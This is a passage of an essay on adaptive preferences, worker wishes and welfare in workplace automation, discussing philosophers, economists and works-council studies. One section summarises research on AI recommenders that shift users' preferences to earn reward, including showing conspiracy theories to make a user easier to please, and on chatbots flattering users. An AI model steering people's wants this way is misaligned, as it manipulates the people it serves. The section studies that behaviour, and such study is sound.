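If a clerk accepts the tool, there is still an 80% chance that it would help them, because all the acceptances come from clerks who haven't adapted. Adaptation therefore makes wishes less trustworthy only when they are the kind it would produce, so a wish for something people have long gone without is as trustworthy as before.

Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about women's empowerment in poor countries, worries that if deprived people's wants are seen as not really their own, outsiders can ignore whatever they say. Yet people with few options often think about them very carefully, because a mistake can do serious harm. Khader therefore treats adaptive preferences as deficits in flourishing that are causally linked to deprivation and help to perpetuate it. On this account, someone with such a preference can be as capable of judgement as anyone else.

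Khader calls her alternative deliberative perfectionism. It is perfectionist because it relies on a view of what basic flourishing requires, which gives outsiders a reason to ask questions. It is deliberative because outsiders must work out with the people concerned whether anything is wrong and what would help. Their suspicion can easily be mistaken. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a mother who can't feed her daughter and sees that the girl must marry a financially stable man to survive. Khader's taxonomy counts this kind of forced trade-off as a type of adaptive preference, but the paper argues that it shouldn't. The narrower usage seems better, because the mother's wants may not have changed. She would presumably choose differently if she had food, and nobody needs to improve her preferences to help her.

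### Three workers and their wishes

These theories give different answers about automation. Imagine an insurance clerk who has typed handwritten claims into a database for twenty years. The work is monotonous, but the clerk says it suits them and refuses software that would read the forms. Elster would ask whether the clerk stopped caring about more interesting work because none was available. His test is that if people know they are free either to do something or not to do it, necessity can't have shaped their wish to do it. By that test, a clerk who turns down a firm offer of more interesting work genuinely prefers typing.

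The test seems too generous when the offer is new, since twenty years of low expectations won't disappear the day the manager announces it. Elster himself quotes Sen's similar point that farm workers' initial reluctance to move to the city doesn't imply a lasting dislike. Most employers also offer the software without promising better work afterwards. A clerk who hates typing may still refuse the software because they expect to lose their job, which is a forced trade-off like the mother's.

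A call-centre agent whose employer has replaced the agent's judgement with a script and a timer might want AI to take over the entire job. Limited options can still shape this wish, even though the agent is plainly unhappy with what is available and so seems not to have adapted to it. The survey offers only two options, and the agent might rank a wider set in either of these ways.

| | Ranking, from best to worst |
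|---|---|
| Agent who hasn't adapted | Job with discretion restored, job automated, job as it is now |
| Agent who has adapted | Job automated, job with discretion restored, job as it is now |

Both agents would rate automation a 5. An agent with the upper ranking still wants what the employer took away, and chooses automation as the better of two poor options. Elster counts wanting something unavailable as a sign that preferences haven't adapted. An agent with the lower ranking may have decided that talking to customers was never worth doing, which could be sour grapes, or they might have disliked it from the start. An employer who relied on the ratings would automate the work for both agents, but removing the script instead could help the first agent more.

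The third worker is the librarian who dreaded losing the cataloguing but felt fine a few months after AI took it over. Research on affective forecasting found that people often make the best of what they can't undo, which is close to what Elster describes. The librarian's comments about the change would help show what happened. "Cataloguing was always pointless" sounds like sour grapes, especially from someone who used to be proud of it, while "I've come to enjoy running the reading group" sounds more like planning or simple discovery. Elster suggests this contrast between running down what is lost and valuing what remains, but only as a tendency.

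The table shows what each philosopher would probably say about the three cases.

| | Clerk who refuses automation | Agent who wants the whole job automated | Librarian who is content after losing a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Faults the refusal if the clerk lost interest in better work because it was unavailable | Faults the wish only if the agent has stopped wanting discretion for that reason | Faults the contentment if it comes from running down the lost task |
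| Sen | Contentment is weak evidence that the job is good | Unhappiness is informative, but the agent may be asking for too little | Contentment is weak evidence that nothing was lost |
| Nussbaum | Faults the job if it leaves no room for judgement | Faults the job for the same reason | Finds no fault if the remaining work still allows judgement and contact |
| Bruckner | No fault if the clerk endorses the refusal on reflection | No fault if the agent endorses the wish on reflection | No fault if the librarian endorses the new preferences on reflection |
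| Khader | Suspects the refusal only if it keeps the clerk deprived, and would ask the clerk | Would look for a forced trade-off | Probably sees no adaptive preference, since nothing basic is missing |

The table has no row for Dorsey because he would ask the same question about every worker, whether the wish is good for them, and wouldn't consider adaptation in answering it.

Nussbaum and Khader wrote mainly about severe deprivation, and their standards are too coarse for most wishes about automation. A librarian who loses cataloguing, or an editor who loses copy-editing, may be worse off without falling below any reasonable threshold for a decent life. Elster's account covers such cases, but it depends on knowing how a preference arose, which a survey rating can't show. For the call-centre agent, the accounts mostly lead to the same advice, which is to ask what the agent would want if the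 job were better.

### Telling adaptation from settled taste

Elster's main test for separating adaptation from learning is whether the change reverses. Suppose 80% of a group of claims clerks refuse the software. Their employer gives them all six months with it and more varied work, after which only 30% would refuse it. The employer then returns them to typing for six months and asks again.

| Share who would refuse | Before | After six months with the software | After six more months without it |
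|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks learned something about the alternative | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Clerks adapt to whatever they have | 80% | 30% | 80% |

If the clerks learned something, their later preferences deserve more weight, because they now know both ways of working. If they only adapted to what they had, neither answer shows which arrangement is better for them. Real results would probably fall in between. Dependence can also be mistaken for learning, since people who can no longer work without a tool will keep wanting it after it is gone. Elster recognises that addiction can look irreversible in the same way as learning. Researchers could check for dependence by testing whether the clerks typed more slowly or anxiously than they did at the start.

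Elster also proposes looking at how people rank options unrelated to the change. When the fox gives up on the grapes, he has no reason to switch his preference from raspberries to strawberries. People can reasonably become indifferent between two unavailable things, since they don't need to distinguish finely between them, but reversing their order is suspicious. In Elster's example, a farm labourer moves to the city and comes to prefer the mechanised farming he used to rank last. If the librarian once preferred cataloguing rare books to cataloguing paperbacks and now, with both gone, prefers the paperbacks, something other than planning has probably changed their tastes. The cause could still be learning, so this test works best alongside the trial.

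An easier approach is to ask people what they would change about their job if anything were possible. Those who want many things they can't have are less likely to have limited their wishes to what is available, which gives some reason to believe them when they say they like typing. If a person describes their current job as ideal, they may be lucky, or they may have stopped imagining alternatives. Elster thinks the second explanation is more likely the fewer options a person has.

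Researchers could also compare people with similar tastes but different options, such as new clerks whom a company randomly assigns to offices with or without varied work. If the clerks without varied work gradually lose interest in variety while the others keep it, their limited options are probably the cause.

All these methods need more than a single question asked on a single occasion. Elster concludes that "ethics needs history", because two people can have the same preference when it is adaptive for only one of them. The WORKBank survey measured people's enjoyment of a task and their wish to automate it in the same session, so it can't show whether a contented worker's low automation rating reflects taste or resignation.

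### When new options bring new wants

People who stop adapting their wishes to limited options may become less satisfied even when their lives improve. Elster mentions a classic study of American soldiers in which men in the services with better chances of promotion were more frustrated with the promotion system. They may have expected too much, or the prospect of promotion may have made them want it again. An employer who starts offering useful AI tools could likewise see satisfaction fall among workers who had never thought of complaining.

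Elster builds a general argument from the Industrial Revolution. The figures below are invented but follow the pattern he sets out. They give people's satisfaction with each way of life, judged first by their wants before industrialisation and then by their wants afterwards.

| | Before industry | With industry | With industry and wider benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by earlier wants | 10 | 8 | 7 |
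| Judged by later wants | 3 | 6 | 12 |

In Elster's example, people's satisfaction falls from 10 to 6 when industry arrives, yet nobody wants to go back, because by their new standards the old life would score only 3. Someone who judges only by total satisfaction has to conclude that industry was a mistake. Elster disagrees. He thinks that gaining wants of one's own can be worth some frustration, and that if only satisfaction mattered, we might as well solve social problems with tranquillisers.

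Elster concedes that some of the frustration may come from inflated hopes rather than new wants. Another problem is that he treats autonomy as something to weigh against welfare. An objective list theorist could count autonomy as part of welfare, but a hedonist would say that Elster has described people becoming worse off and called it progress.

People whose wants shift can also approve a series of changes that leaves them with less of everything. Elster takes an example from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, in which a person always wants more of whatever they have least of. In a version about work, this person might have half an hour of free time and an hour and a half of absorbing work each day.

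| | Free time (hours) | Absorbing work (hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| After one change | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| After two changes | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| After three changes | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Each change gives the worker more of what they were short of, so they welcome it, but after three changes they have less of both than they had at the start. The example is extreme, but people's wishes may well reflect what they currently lack, as the research on psychological needs suggested. An employer who automates one task at a time and asks for new ratings after each could therefore follow every wish and still make the job worse. Occasionally asking workers to compare their current job with the one they had at the start would help.

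### Choosing between an earlier and a later self

The Industrial Revolution example leaves open which wants should count. The philosopher L. A. Paul raised the same problem for individual choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something they could learn only by having it and also alters their core preferences (Mathony and Messerli, 2022, *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*). Her best-known example is having a child.

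Paul thinks people want to make big decisions by imagining what each future would be like for them. A transformative experience interferes with this because they can't imagine the experience in advance. Even if they could, they would judge it by preferences they are about to lose. One response she considers is to value an experience for what it reveals. A person might decide to become a parent partly to find out what parenthood is like, even if it doesn't make them happier.

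Mathony and Messerli tested the part of this argument about imagination. They reasoned that if transformative experiences are unusually hard to imagine, people should be worse at predicting how happy those experiences will make them. They combined affective forecasting studies, some about transformative events such as a serious disease and others about ordinary events such as a football match. People's forecasts were inaccurate for both kinds of event, but no less accurate for the transformative ones.

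This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that big changes at work needn't be harder to predict than small ones. But it assumes that the two kinds of event differ systematically only in whether they are transformative, which is hard to accept because a disease differs from a football match in many other ways. It also barely addresses the problem of changed preferences. An illustrator considering a switch from drawing to directing an image generator might correctly predict that they will be happy in two years because they will no longer care about drawing. They could still wonder whether that is a reason to make the change or to avoid it.

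Most automation isn't transformative in Paul's sense. Tax preparers who hand over their appointment bookings will presumably care about the same things afterwards. The problem is more plausible for people who lose a craft they spent years learning, or whose habits change gradually. In one of the experiments on working with AI, people used a chatbot more after two tasks with it. That alone doesn't show that anyone's core preferences changed, but it suggests how such a change could begin without anyone deciding to make it.

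### AI systems that change what people want

An AI system may influence the preferences its designers use to judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. AI researchers often model a system as choosing actions that move the world from one state to another. A single, fixed reward function scores every step, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. In the paper's version, the person has a changeable cognitive state, written $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another.

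Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender system can show him one or do nothing. Bob's original self scores a conspiracy theory at −100 and doing nothing at 0. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the next one at +100. If the system does nothing for a step, he returns to his original state. Suppose the system earns whatever score Bob gives at the time. Over $H$ steps, showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns

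$$-100 + 100(H - 1) = 100(H - 2)$$

which beats doing nothing whenever there are more than two steps. The system accepts one bad score in order to create a Bob who is easier to please. Over five steps, the result depends on whose standards the designers use.

| Standard | Always show conspiracy theories | Do nothing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's standards at the start | −500 | 0 | Do nothing |
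| Bob's standards at each moment | +300 | 0 | Show them |
| Bob's standards at the end | +500 | 0 | Show them |

Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers don't justify siding with Bob's original self, as most people would. With the same numbers, a different story can make the influence look desirable. Suppose a translator hates correcting machine translations (−100) but comes to like it after doing it once (+100). The translator may have discovered an interesting skill, or may have given up on translating. The table would be the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the translator has learned or adapted.

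Always using a person's original standards isn't safe either. It can lock in whatever they happened to want at the start, so if Bob had begun as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one. It can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does little about it. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into writing, and he comes to hate the life. The AI should keep pushing if it goes by his original standards, even though Derek later scores every step at −10.

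Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such systems and find flaws in all of them. A system could use the standards a person would have developed without AI, but then it would not help them improve those standards. Designers could choose one set of standards as correct, but this assumes they already know which set that is. Planning only one step ahead removes some of a system's incentives to influence people, but the system is still rewarded for the immediate clicks that clickbait gets, even though clickbait reduces trust later.

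The most cautious goal allows the system to act only if every self the person could become would find the result at least as good as doing nothing. Among the actions that pass this test, the system picks one that can't be improved for some selves without making it worse for others. This rules out harm by the standards of any possible self, but often leaves the system with nothing to do. For example, Bob's system is not allowed to show him a conspiracy theory, because his original self objects.

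These deliberately simple examples assume that designers know exactly how a person's standards will change. They prove that a goal can fail, but they don't show how often real systems influence people in this way. Carroll and colleagues argue that familiar training methods resemble some of the flawed goals. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to judging each moment by the standards people hold at that moment. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers is more like judging the whole exchange by the standards people hold at the end, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users. If a company trained a work assistant on how satisfied people were after months of use, the assistant could earn a good score by doing better work or by making people want more of what it already did.

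Employers make a similar choice when they decide when to ask workers about automation. Workers asked only beforehand haven't tried the tool, and those asked only a year later may have adapted to it. If an employer automates only what workers approve of both before and after, appointment booking will probably meet that standard. The claims clerk's typing won't, because the clerk objects now. The clerk would keep typing, even if, after a year of more varied work, they would have been glad they stopped.

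## Who should decide when a wish and a person's welfare seem to part

A worker's wishes can change after a change at work, and they can conflict with other evidence about what is good for the worker. Someone then has to decide which wishes or evidence to act on. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have suggested four broad answers: do what the person wants, do what they would want if they were better informed, do what is best for them, or let everyone affected agree on rules.

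A nurse in the survey by Ghia and colleagues rated ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful, but recording patients' medical information and vital signs as less meaningful. Ghia and colleagues don't report whether this nurse wanted the recording automated, but workers in the survey generally wanted more automation of tasks that felt more pointless to them. Suppose that the nurse does want it automated, and that the hospital can buy software to do it.

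The recording might help the nurse more than one would expect from the rating. Patients may mention a new pain while someone takes their blood pressure, and that could make the test results easier to interpret. The recording also matters to the patients, and one with an unstable heartbeat might have different priorities from the workers in the survey. For tasks that felt pointless, those workers preferred fast, simple AI, cared less about explanations or extreme precision, and thought less human involvement was needed.

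### Let the worker decide

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that even ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. He thought that when society interferes with someone for their own good, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. But if someone doesn't know a bridge is unsafe and is about to step onto it, Mill allowed others to pull them back when there is no time to warn them, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, others should warn them and then let them cross. Similarly, the hospital could tell the nurse how the software had worked out on other wards, but should then let the nurse choose.

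The people who would decide for workers may predict no better than the workers themselves, so evidence that workers mispredict their feelings doesn't refute Mill. In METR's first trial, outside experts' forecasts were even further off than the developers' own. For *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) surveyed managers at 440 German companies in 2025. After a pilot project, 40 companies had dropped an AI application in IT, 21 in human resources and 15 in procurement, and in quite a few cases they had expected too much.

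All the companies had a works council, an elected body that represents employees, and the researchers interviewed members of 233 of these councils. A quarter of the managers thought employees' acceptance of AI was high, compared with 40% of the works council members, so at least one group seems to misjudge what employees think.

Employers and developers also have interests of their own. *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026) reports that designers' use of AI depended largely on their leaders' priorities, and that calls for efficiency suited managers better than designers. A hospital that says it is overriding a nurse's wish for the nurse's own good may be doing it to save money.

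The economist Robert Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, defends deferring to people's wishes without claiming that people judge their welfare well. He argues that it is in each person's interest to have more opportunity. A 30-year-old choosing a pension plan has reason to want a larger pension even without knowing whether they will spend it on a world cruise, care for dementia or a bequest for stray dogs. By this reasoning, software that the nurse may use or ignore is an improvement even if the nurse uses it badly. Software that takes over the recording on every ward is different, because it removes an option as well as adding one.

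The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the kind of life people are able to have matters most. Sugden replies that this is an outside observer's view, whereas he is advising citizens about which arrangements to agree to. *Taking psychology seriously* draws on self-determination theory to object that Sugden's criterion, though an improvement, takes too little from psychology.

The pension example also makes deferring to people's wishes look easier than it is. People can save money until they know what they want, but a nurse who stops using a skill at 30 may have lost it by 50. And, as in the example of the rising quota, giving each worker an extra option can leave all of them with less free time.

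Mill's argument also covers only part of the nurse's case. He thought people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others, and bad readings harm patients. The nurse can decide how to spend the shift, but not how accurate the software has to be.

### Follow the wish the worker would have with better information

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. The philosopher Peter Railton asked instead what a fully informed version of a person would want their actual self to want. In his example, Lonnie feels ill while travelling and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.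 Railton's approach avoids Griffin's caviar problem, because a fully informed self who loved caviar would know that the actual person doesn't.

Sugden mainly objects that this ideal self has no known basis in psychology. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists who try to recover true preferences implicitly picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without explaining how this agent reasons. They describe an experiment in which students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. The difference looks irrational because both groups would go home with either a mug or cash, but nothing in the experiment shows whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high.

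The nurse's wish could depend on the question in the same way. A nurse who records vital signs might refuse to hand the task over to software, while a nurse with the same tastes whose ward already uses the software might refuse to take the task back. More facts about the software wouldn't show which of them has the true preference.

Some philosophers think economists can correct preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, calls Sugden's critique powerful but looks for a way to measure welfare without imposing other people's values. Sugden takes her to propose that the ideal reasoning should start from what the person currently cares about, and he replies that this also shifts with context. *The Econ within or the Econ above* appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's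 attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. That may remove the inner agent, but it doesn't settle the price of the mug, since a person could consistently value it at either figure.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs and a customer picks a more expensive one, it is reasonable to assume that the customer would rather have paid less. Many errors about automation are similar, such as overestimating how much time a chatbot will save. Correcting them doesn't require imagining an ideal self. But no fact determines how much a nurse should care about talking to patients compared with interpreting tests. The sensible use of this approach is therefore to give the nurse the facts and ask again, rather than calculate what an ideal nurse would say.

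Even then, the hospital has to choose how to present the facts. Sugden points out that investment firms can truthfully describe the same fund by its yearly return or its final value, and that people may value the fund differently as a result. Similarly, the hospital could truthfully tell a nurse with 20 patients that the software saves two minutes per patient or 40 minutes per shift, and neither description is neutral.

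### Aim at the worker's welfare

Gabriel considers AI that does what is objectively best for a person. He thinks people disagree less about well-being than one might expect, because the most widespread accounts include goods such as health, security, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. AI with this aim wouldn't help people harm themselves, but AI that followed their informed preferences might, since someone can know all the facts and still want something harmful.

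But Gabriel doesn't think well-being is enough. Stealing may be in a person's interest even though they have no right to do it, and an AI needs a way to weigh one person's interests against another's. Software designed only for the nurse's well-being might take fewer readings to give the nurse a calmer shift. Gabriel therefore favours principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair.

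*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a broader version of this aim for an economy in which AI can do most intellectual work. Ruan would judge a system by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. The theory includes critical thresholds, below which gains elsewhere can't make up for a loss. For example, more interesting work might not compensate a nurse for losing all job security. The theory also requires that people keep their agency, which presumably stops an employer from imposing whatever raises a flourishing score. However, Ruan deliberately gives no formula and leaves calibration for later, so nobody can yet use the theory to work out whether the nurse would gain or lose.

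Existing questionnaires don't solve the measurement problem either. Infante and colleagues warn that people's judgements of their own lives depend partly on what they happen to be thinking about. Nurses who have just answered ten questions about paperwork may give paperwork too much weight when they rate their lives.

The other worry is paternalism. Infante and colleagues describe a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The chocolate really is pleasant, so the child isn't making a mistake, and the parent is overriding the child's wish rather than correcting it. A hospital that made nurses keep recording vital signs because of a well-being score would be treating them the same way, and few nurses would accept that.

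Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler reply that some steering is unavoidable. A cafeteria director has to put something at the front of the counter, and customers will take more of whatever is there, so she may as well choose what is best for them and leave the rest available. The hospital must also decide whether the software starts switched on or off. This is a good argument for choosing the default carefully, but it doesn't justify removing the alternative. It also assumes that the person in charge knows what is good for people, and hospital managers know much less about which tasks are good for nurses than cafeteria directors know about which foods are healthy.

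Measuring welfare doesn't commit anyone to paternalism. According to Infante and colleagues, Hausman supports correcting preferences in order to measure welfare but has serious reservations about using the results to nudge people. A hospital could measure how its nurses are doing, show them the results and leave the decision to them.

### Agree on fair rules

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. The hospital's software would then follow rules for ward records that nurses, patients, doctors and managers had agreed on, rather than try to satisfy anyone's preferences as fully as possible. Some people could have a stronger say on some points. In one of their examples, most users would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but copyright holders might have a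 veto. In the hospital, patients might be able to veto unchecked readings, and nurses might be able to veto the use of records to time their work.

One objection is that people may not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that if a system hardly affects others, people who disagree can each use their own. This would work for a nurse's private notes, but not for records that the whole ward relies on. They also suggest that AI could follow rules that people would hypothetically agree to, but someone would have to work out what those rules are, which is much like working out what an ideal self would want. They argue more convincingly that people can agree on a few rules more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences.

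People can also agree on something that makes them worse off, so it matters whether giving workers a say improves their lives in practice. Grund, Sliwka and Titz (2023), in *Works Councils as Gatekeepers*, model one way it could. In a simplified version, an employer introduces a new practice if

$$\pi + \kappa u \geq 0$$

where $\pi$ is the effect on profit, $u$ is the effect on workers' well-being, and $\kappa$ is the weight the employer gives to well-being. A works council raises $\kappa$. Suppose that a practice raises profit by 3 and lowers well-being by 2. An employer with a $\kappa$ of 0.5 introduces it, because 3 − 1 = 2, but an employer with a $\kappa$ of 2 doesn't, because 3 − 4 = −1. Where there is a council, the practices that employers do introduce should therefore be better for workers.

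Grund and colleagues tested this on two older practices, formal performance appraisals and feedback interviews. They used 9,857 responses from German employees between 2014 and 2018 to measure how each person's job satisfaction changed with the practice. The table gives the changes in standard deviations.

| Practice | With a works council | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Performance appraisal | +0.11 | −0.06 |
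| Feedback interview | +0.12 | −0.16 |

Both gains at firms with a council are clearly above zero, but the falls at firms without one can't be distinguished from zero. The pattern came from firms without collective bargaining agreements, which suggests that unions can serve the same purpose as councils. For feedback interviews, firm size explains part of the difference. Firms with councils may also differ in ways the study didn't measure.

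The model also assumes that everyone knows $u$, but with automation, $u$ is in doubt. A council that overestimates how much nurses will enjoy the software would give more weight to a mistaken forecast.

A 1991 Finnish law allows a better test of cause and effect. It gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, compared how firms above and below that size changed afterwards. Workers' ratings of their job quality rose by 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the analysis, but the true effect could be from about zero to a third of a standard deviation. Only about half of the firms just above the threshold introduced representation because of the law, so the effect in the firms that did may be roughly twice as large. The law had no clear effect on how many workers quit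 and none on sick leave. During a recession, it reduced involuntary job losses by about 2 percentage points, or 14%.

*What Does Codetermination Do?*, a review of research on worker representation, finds zero or small positive effects overall, and suggests that this is partly because the laws give workers little authority. *Job satisfaction and workplace representation in Europe* (2025) finds that workers with representation are less satisfied than those without it, even after attempts to correct for reverse causation, which may not fully succeed. Grund and colleagues note, for example, that German workers often set up councils when their firm is in trouble. These studies give little reason to expect representation to make workers much happier, but the Finnish evidence suggests that it can protect their jobs, at least in a recession.

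None of these studies is about AI. Councils can also only affect decisions they take part in. In the survey by Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 53% of works councils took part in introducing new technology, but only 35% took part in planning it, when companies make the important design choices. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) explains that German councils generally have a right to information about any AI project. Their stronger rights often apply when a system affects conduct or health and safety, or could monitor employees. If software made nursing duller but did none of those things, a council might have little bargaining power.

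Giving workers a say doesn't necessarily reduce automation. Among 28,007 European employees, those with more influence over their organisation's decisions were more likely to use AI, even after accounting for skills and type of work (*From Exposure to Adoption*, 2026). But workers may be consulted without gaining real influence. *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* calls consultation "participation washing" when it has no connection to worker organisation or collective bargaining.

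### Where the answers agree

Whether the four answers conflict depends on what the nurse knows and why the nurse wants the change.

| The nurse's situation | Current wish | Informed wish | Welfare | Fair rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the facts, wants to hand over the recording and would be better off | Automate | Automate | Automate | Automate if the readings are safe |
| Wants to hand it over, but only because of a mistaken belief that the saved time will go to interpreting tests | Explain, then let the nurse choose | Don't automate on these terms | Probably don't automate on these terms | Negotiate over the saved time |
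| Knows the facts, wants to hand it over and would be worse off | Automate | Automate | Keep the task | Follow the ward's agreement |
| Knows the facts, wants to keep it and would be better off without it | Keep the task | Keep the task | Encourage automation | Follow the ward's agreement |

In the first two situations, the answers lead to mostly the same actions. The hospital should check that the software's readings are safe, tell the nurse what will happen to the time it saves, and then go ahead if the nurse still wants it. The serious conflict is in the last two, where the nurse knows the facts and still wants what seems worse. Nobody knows how common this is. Most of the evidence that wishes and welfare diverge is about people who didn't know what they would get.

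Even in the last two situations, the hospital can't simply see that the nurse would be worse off. It has to infer this from a questionnaire or from other nurses, and the informed nurse's disagreement is a reason to doubt the inference. Suppose that informed nurses judge their own case correctly 80% of the time and a questionnaire does so 70% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the chance that the nurse is right is

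$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

So even someone who cares only about welfare should usually let this nurse decide. If the two accuracy figures were swapped, the questionnaire would be right 63% of the time, and the hospital would have to choose between the nurse's welfare and the nurse's right to decide. With current measures, it is hard to see how a hospital could be confident that it was in that position.

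### What employers can do in practice

A reversible trial is compatible with all four answers. The hospital could run the software for three months and then let each nurse go back to recording by hand. The nurses could then judge the software from experience, including whether patients still told them things. But the trial is reversible only if the hospital keeps enough staff to do the recording by hand and the nurses stay in practice. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research showing that people persist with failing projects because of what they have already invested, so a hospital that has paid for a five-year licence may not judge the trial fairly. Being able to go back may also make nurses less content with the software, since people try harder to like what they can't undo.

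A trial with volunteers shows only how well the software suits people who wanted to try it. To learn whether people's wishes are a good guide to what improves their lives, the hospital would need something like the preference trials that medical researchers use.

Asking nurses again after the trial lets them revise wishes they formed without knowing the software, but it doesn't show whether they have learned something or merely adapted. Kanwal and Tran note that people often come to value an option more because they chose it, mostly when they had a weak or uncertain preference to begin with. So a nurse who moves from a firm 1 to a 4 has probably learned more than one who started at a hesitant 3.

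The wording and timing of the question matter too. The hospital could ask a random half of the nurses whether they want to keep the software, and the other half whether they want the recording back. If most nurses in both halves prefer whatever they have now, their preferences are weak evidence either way. The hospital should also ask at different points in the shift. Infante and colleagues describe workers who chose a snack for the following week and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier.

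Before any of this, the hospital should say who will get the saved time. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack asked managers at companies that saw productivity gains from AI how they used those gains. Of these managers, who could give several answers, 82% said they invested the time in better products and fewer errors, 70% in less overtime, 68% in more challenging jobs and 47% in less intense work, while 40% said they cut staff. A nurse who asks for automation could get any of these, and might want some much more than others.

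A promise about the time removes that ambiguity, but it doesn't help nurses predict how much they will enjoy an extra half hour of interpreting tests. The promise also has to bind the employer. In the German survey, 31 companies had an agreement specifically about AI in 2025, up from four in 2024. An agreement for the whole ward protects nurses better than separate promises to each of them, because it can limit how far the hospital raises everyone's workload.

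Finally, the hospital can measure well-being alongside wishes by asking nurses short questions at random moments in their shifts and a broader question about their work every few months. This could reveal a loss that nurses hadn't connected with the software, such as fewer conversations with patients. It wouldn't show that the software caused the loss unless some comparable wards went without it. It also wouldn't settle what to do if nurses felt calmer but thought their work mattered less, since the answer depends on what welfare is.

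Nurses may also distort their answers if they expect the hospital to take away a tool they like after a low score, or to use a high score to justify assigning them more patients. A record of how each nurse feels during the day is itself a form of monitoring. Nurses would have less reason to worry if their own representatives held the individual answers and gave the hospital only averages for each ward.
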